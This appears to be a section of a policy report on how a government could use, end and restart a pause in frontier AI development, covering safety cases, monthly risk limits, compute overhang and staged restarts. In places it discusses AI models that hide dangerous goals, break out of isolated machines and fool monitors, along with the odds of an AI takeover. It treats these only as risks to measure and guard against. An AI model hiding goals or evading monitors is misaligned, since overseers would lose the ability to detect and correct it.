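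Some results would be easy to overstate. If a monitor caught all of 60 simulated escapes, researchers could be about 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 5% of escapes like those. It might do much worse against kinds of escape its designers had not imagined, so another team should invent the tests. If auditors found 18 of 20 goals that researchers had planted in models, their true success rate could still be as low as 68%. Goals that arise naturally in training may also be harder to find than planted ones.

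Some useful work would be more routine, such as repairing flawed training tasks of the kind Anthropic has linked to misbehavior. If a company had 5,000 training tasks and a person with AI assistance needed two hours to check each one, 60 people could finish in about a month. The company could then repair the faulty tasks before it resumed reinforcement learning. Negative results would also count as progress, particularly if they showed that a safety method companies already relied on did not work.

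After three months, the organizers could review the first publications and decide whether to raise the floor. In a six-month pause, they should probably leave it near 5%. Raising it to 25% would supply 250,000 chips, more than 200 per researcher, and researchers could not design enough worthwhile experiments on short notice to use them all. A higher floor would make more sense in a longer pause, or if AI agents proved able to run good experiments with little supervision.

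### How a pause could be wasted

The earliest sign that the pause was being wasted would be idle research chips. If the chips set aside for safety research were still mostly unused in the third month, while researchers waited for passwords or legal approval, the government would have stopped development without getting much in return. Outsiders could easily notice this if the regulator published how many of these chips were in use each week.

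A busy project could also achieve little. Companies might publish thousands of files that nobody else could run, or count ordinary product improvements as safety research. Academics might produce dozens of papers about small, old models because they had no access to the newest ones. If officials judged success by the number of papers or the amount of compute used, all of this would look like progress.

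A better measure is whether the research changes what companies do when they start training again. Before the pause ends, each company could state which monitors, tests or training methods it will adopt because of the research, and which existing ones it will drop because they failed. The pause would have done little except delay the danger if companies planned to train their next models exactly as they would have six months earlier, but with many new ideas for making them more capable.

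## Deciding when and how to lift the pause

From the first day of a pause, companies will want to know what would end it. A law could set an end date, list safeguards that companies must put in place first, require each company to show that further development is safe, or leave the decision to elected politicians.

| Ending | Who decides | On what evidence | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Legislators, in advance | Whatever they knew when they passed the law | Too early, if the safety work runs late |
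| Completed safeguards | The regulator | An inspection or test of each item | Too early if the list is easy, never if one item is impossible |
| Accepted safety case | The regulator or an independent board | The company's argument and test results | Never if reviewers are strict, too early if they give in to pressure |
| Political decision | The president or Congress | Anything, including China's progress and the stock market | Either |

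### Dates, checklists and political decisions

A fixed end date lets investors plan and spares officials from taking responsibility for the restart. But the date is a guess, because nobody can predict when a research breakthrough will come. American towns and counties have set fixed terms for their pauses on building data centers. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* recommends at least 180 days, so that residents have time to take part. Groton, Connecticut, paused larger data centers for a year and later banned those above 12,500 square feet. Elsewhere, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, many of these pauses end once permanent standards are in place, and the standards may matter more to developers than the pause did.

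The AI Futures Project also sees a full halt as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. A checklist would suit that purpose, and might require evaluators at every company, a successful shutdown drill, and monitors that miss fewer than 5% of simulated escapes. The 737 MAX flew again after Boeing and the airlines had completed a similar list, and funding for gain-of-function research resumed once officials had a new review system.

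How long a pause lasts and what it achieves depend on the conditions officials set for lifting it. If the conditions cover only equipment and paperwork, companies could meet them in weeks with models that are no more trustworthy than before. If companies must "solve alignment," the pause may never end. The Future of Life Institute would allow superintelligence only once there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, as well as public support, which could take decades. Officials should write down the conditions before the pause starts, or they will be tempted to add another whenever companies meet the last one.

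A president can weigh things that inspectors don't measure, such as a war or a surprisingly good Chinese model. The pressure would mostly be to end the pause early, since companies would lose money every day it lasted and nobody could prove that it had prevented a disaster. But an official who approves a restart will get the blame if it goes wrong, and so has a reason to delay.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a unilateral pause in which a company stops training first and resumes if others do not follow. This gives the pause a clear purpose, but someone has to decide whether, for example, a delayed Chinese release counts as following. Irving admits that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence.

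Safety research may not supply a natural stopping point either. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models pauses after which development resumes along the same path as before. In this model, the pause length that minimizes risk is either zero or the longest that the lead over a rival allows. If a month of research reduces risk by more than running current models for that month adds, so does the next month. Officials who wait for research to stop being useful would therefore wait until a rival forced them to restart.

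### How a company would argue that it is safe to continue

A safety case is a company's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity keeps risk below a stated level. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where American reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

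The company starts with a specific claim, such as that training its next model on isolated machines for three months carries less than a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. It then breaks the claim into testable parts. For example, it might estimate a 10% chance that the model will have dangerous goals and hide them, a 20% chance that such a model could break out of the machines, and a 10% chance that the monitors would miss the attempt. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.2%. Each estimate needs evidence, such as blind audits for the first and simulated escapes for the other two.

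Reviewers would then look for reasons the parts might fail together. A model skilled enough to break out is probably also good at fooling monitors. If the monitors miss half of its attempts instead of a tenth, the risk is 1%, and the company has not made its case. Reviewers should also ask what the company left out, such as an employee who copies the model or a run that produces a much stronger model than planned.

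Hastings-Woodhouse proposed rules for a hypothetical government AI project. Technical teams would present their safety case to a board of experts, which could approve the next step only by a supermajority. A separate team with no responsibility for managing the risks would estimate them. Each safety case would also include an emergency plan in case the model proved dangerous after the company started using it internally.

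She concludes that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. METR could not rule out misalignment at Anthropic, which supports her conclusion. A government that demanded a full case might therefore prolong the pause for many years. It could instead require a case for only the next step, such as one training run with no internet access. Reviewers could judge that narrower case more easily, but a series of individually reasonable steps could still lead to a dangerous outcome.

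### What a 1% monthly limit would allow

The AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that the government could limit the existential risk from each company to, for example, less than 1% a month. Outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk, and the regulator would take a weighted average, using the same weights for every company.

The group's example uses its 18-month path from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts, and puts the chance that AI irreversibly takes over at 75% if nobody slows down. With good risk limits, the group thinks, the US could cut that to around 40% and still stay ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so if each company runs exactly a 1% risk every month, the total risk is

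1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

This is close to the target, but it assumes, among other things, that the companies' risks are independent. If all three used the same flawed method and would always fail in the same month, the total would be 1 − 0.99^18, or about 17%. It also assumes that the risk is constant, but the group expects less risk early on, so it would set the maximum for any single month above 1%. In Gan's scenario, which uses the group's figures, three-quarters of the danger from proceeding at full speed comes in the last three months.

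The calculation also assumes that development still takes 18 months, although the limit is meant to slow it down. If it took 30 months, there would be 90 company-months, and a 1% risk in each would add up to about 60%. A monthly limit therefore permits more total risk the longer development takes. In practice, companies might stay well below the limit most of the time. One policy that Gan simulated kept within a somewhat looser limit, and its total risk was only 8%. Gan points out that a budget for the total risk would control it more directly.

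A 1% risk per month is extremely high by the standards of other industries, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is roughly 1 in 73,000 per hour, or 14,000 times the aviation limit. Human extinction would also be far worse than a plane crash. The group defends the number only because it thinks even 1% may be very hard to achieve while AI is improving so quickly.

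The aviation limit also rests on much better data, because engineers can test parts until they break and can learn from millions of flights. Nobody has data on AI takeovers, and estimates of the risk vary widely. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5–10%.

These differences would determine whether the limit slowed companies down. A 75% total risk averages about 2.5% per company-month, so a 1% limit would force companies to slow down a lot. An assessor who put the total at 10% would get an average of 0.2%, and might not slow anyone down until the very end. On average, the limit restricts companies only if assessors put the total risk at full speed above 42%.

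A company would therefore care a lot about who the assessors were. If three assessors with equal weights estimated its monthly risk at 0.3%, 0.5% and 4%, the average would be 1.6% and the company would have to slow down. Replacing the third assessor with one who estimated 0.4% would lower the average to 0.4%. Nobody could prove the change was corrupt, because the true risk is unknown. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could press for higher ones.

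In August the group still considered risk limits the best system if the government could run them well. By December, according to Lifland, the group had concluded that pacing based on safety cases was "not the right way to pace right now" and preferred caps on research compute. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block training it considers too risky, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge themselves.

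A government could also promise a risk limit and an end date and be unable to keep both. In Gan's scenario, the risk limit is about 1.6% per company per month, and competition from China allows 12 months of delay. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take more than 17 months. That fits within the 30 months available, but if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take 34 months. Nobody has measured this productivity, so officials should say in advance whether the date or the risk limit takes priority.

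### Chips, data and ideas that pile up

A compute overhang could make the end of a pause more dangerous than the development it interrupted, because during the pause factories would keep making chips, companies would still have the data they generated beforehand, and researchers would keep developing ideas.

In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so after a one-year pause it would have four times as much. If better algorithms had also cut the computation needed to train a given model by two-thirds, the company could train as if it had 12 times its old compute. Without a pause, it would have made the same gain over the year, but probably through several models that researchers could study one at a time. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the debate after the 2023 open letter, argues that most of the danger comes from sudden jumps, because they leave people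 much less time to see what an AI is doing and correct it.

The Soviet Union, the US and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union abruptly resumed on September 1, 1961, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

How much accumulates during a pause depends on what the rule restricts. If the government bans only large training runs, companies can keep experimenting and generating data, so nearly everything accumulates except finished models. If companies must use all their compute to serve customers, large experiments stop too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on the compute available for experiments. If that is right, ideas would also accumulate more slowly, but not if the main constraint were researchers' labor. Pacing creates a smaller overhang than a pause because companies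 keep training models.

The size of the jump also depends on how many chips companies buy. If a pause made investors more cautious, so that compute only doubled in a year, and algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient, the jump would be threefold instead of twelvefold.

Supporters of a pause reply that chips serving customers are already in use, so a company that wanted them for a giant training run would have to take them away from paying customers. This would make a sudden switch expensive but would not prevent one, and revenue from those customers would help pay for more chips. The AI Futures Project worries more about long international agreements, under which unused compute could become "dry tinder" for very fast progress if one collapsed.

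Officials could instead limit the stockpile by capping how many new chips each frontier company may install during the pause. Chips are easy to count, but companies would object that they had already signed contracts for them, and rivals abroad might buy the chips instead. The order could also bar companies from training on data they generated during the pause, but that would be harder to enforce because text doesn't carry a reliable date.

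Gan's model suggests a simpler remedy, which is to let the chips accumulate but limit how many a company may use to improve capabilities after the restart. If a company used half of its compute for this before the pause, and its compute has since quadrupled, a limit of one-eighth would hold it to the same amount as before. Development would then continue at roughly its old pace, and the remaining chips could serve customers or support safety research. Better algorithms would still speed up development somewhat, so the regulator might have to set the limit lower.

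Some people think the worry about overhangs is exaggerated. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that taking humans out of AI research will speed it up so much that an overhang will hardly matter. Gan finds a case in which catching up reduces risk. If each month of running a powerful but imperfectly controlled model adds risk, a company that moves through the dangerous stages quickly is exposed to less of it. In this scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing from it. But this assumes that rushing doesn't make each advance more dangerous, and people who worry about overhangs believe that it does.

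### Restarting in stages

A regulator can lift restrictions in stages. Biologists did this after agreeing in 1974 to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

AI developers could restart in steps of effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as chips. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 OpenAI's safety policy required new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic's used a factor of four and Google DeepMind's a factor of six. A company that had to stop and test at every doubling would need four steps to work through a twelvefold overhang, because three doublings give only an eightfold increase. If each step took two months,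 the process would take eight months. With a factor of four or six, two steps would be enough, but researchers would see fewer intermediate models.

Within each step, the regulator could use the checkpoints Hastings-Woodhouse suggests. A company would need approval before pretraining, after pretraining, before using the model internally, and whenever it wanted to give the model new permissions, such as internet access. The approval before internal use may be the most important, because a model in internal use can help build its successor. If a model failed a check, the company would stay at that stage and fix the problem while other companies continued.

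The regulator could also raise, in stages, the share of compute that companies may use to improve capabilities, for example from zero to 5% and then to the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose. They designed the cap to be adjustable, but they think it is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year it gains to set up something more durable. A staged restart isn't enough by itself either, because it makes each jump in capabilities smaller and easier to reverse but doesn't make the final stage safe.

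### Would stopping and restarting be a blunder?

Leicht objects that a country might never regain the favorable conditions it had when it paused. He thinks AI development is currently going fairly well, because there is little overhang, several companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control the supply of chips, and that a pause would put all of this at risk. In a reply to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, he doubts that the companies' finances would survive a pause. Some of their chips would go to other uses, and other groups would look for different routes to advanced AI, perhaps secret ones that need fewer chips. The next race might then start outside the US or in a government laboratory.

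*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* responds that a pause is meant to provide time to improve the current situation, which is not good because alignment is unsolved and the companies are racing. Leicht accepts part of this criticism, but he expects politicians to adopt a worse pause than its supporters want. It would probably apply only to the US and might leave out export controls or limits on internal use. In that case, the US would give up part of its lead for little gain in safety.

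The financial worry is serious. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter," a long period of little funding and slow progress. OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $27 billion a year, roughly half of what it has committed to compute. Revenue has been growing, but investors are still paying for much of the compute because they expect better models. A collapse in investment would limit the overhang, because few new chips would pile up. A government should prepare for either a collapse or a large overhang, because it cannot know beforehand how investors will react.

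The US might also recover its lead faster than Leicht fears. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not being a few months ahead in research. As AI does more of the research, extra chips work like extra researchers, so the US could catch up quickly after slowing down. This argument depends on export controls continuing to work. The chips that would let the US catch up also make an abrupt restart dangerous, so a government that used them to regain the lead would have to give up much of the caution of a staged restart.

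Irving's version of a pause would also reduce the damage, because companies would move staff to alignment research or products instead of laying them off, and so would still have them when development resumed. Leicht's argument is strongest against a long pause by one country with no plan for restarting, and much weaker against a pause of a few months that keeps companies in business and tightens export controls.

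### Keeping a pause from becoming permanent

Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. A national emergency declared by an American president lapses after a year unless it is renewed, but the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force because every president since has renewed it. The July FRONTIER text has a similar weakness, since the Commerce Secretary could keep renewing a halt without anyone else's approval.

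A stronger safeguard would end the pause automatically unless Congress voted to continue it. Congress can already end most emergencies by passing a law, but the president can veto it, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses. If the pause needed a vote to continue, its supporters would have to win a majority. For example, the regulator could order the first 90 days alone, the president could approve another 90, and anything longer would need Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the same principle on a much shorter timescale. Any technician could stop a training run at once, but a senior official would have to approve a stop of more than an hour or so, and the board would make the final decision.

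Congress might fail to vote because of an unrelated dispute, even if most members wanted the pause to continue. The law could guarantee a vote by a set date and prevent a minority of senators from blocking it. Members would also need time to study the evidence, so the regulator should report at least a month before the deadline.

Each time the regulator renews the pause, it should publish its reasons, including which conditions companies have not met, what evidence would satisfy it, and when it expects to have that evidence. Courts can demand such reasons. In California, the developer of a huge data center is challenging Imperial County's moratorium, arguing that the county may use its emergency power only against a current and immediate threat. WilmerHale reports that at a hearing in July 2026 the court pressed the county to identify the "irreparable harm" that justified the moratorium.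 An AI regulator would have to keep some evidence secret, but it could show that evidence to a judge and to the relevant committees in Congress.

Officials could also abuse the restart by approving a friendly company first. With AI speeding up research, a head start of two months could be worth billions of dollars. To prevent this, the regulator could open each stage to every company on the same day, and let any company that had passed its checks begin. The company that was ready first would then have to wait, which would weaken its incentive to do the safety work quickly. Capping the wait, perhaps at 30 days, would limit this problem.

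The end date should apply only to the halt itself. If the rules for a staged restart expired on the same day and Congress was too deadlocked to extend them, developers could immediately use all the chips and ideas they had accumulated over a year. The limits on research compute and the checks at each doubling should therefore continue for about a year after the halt ends and have their own expiry date.
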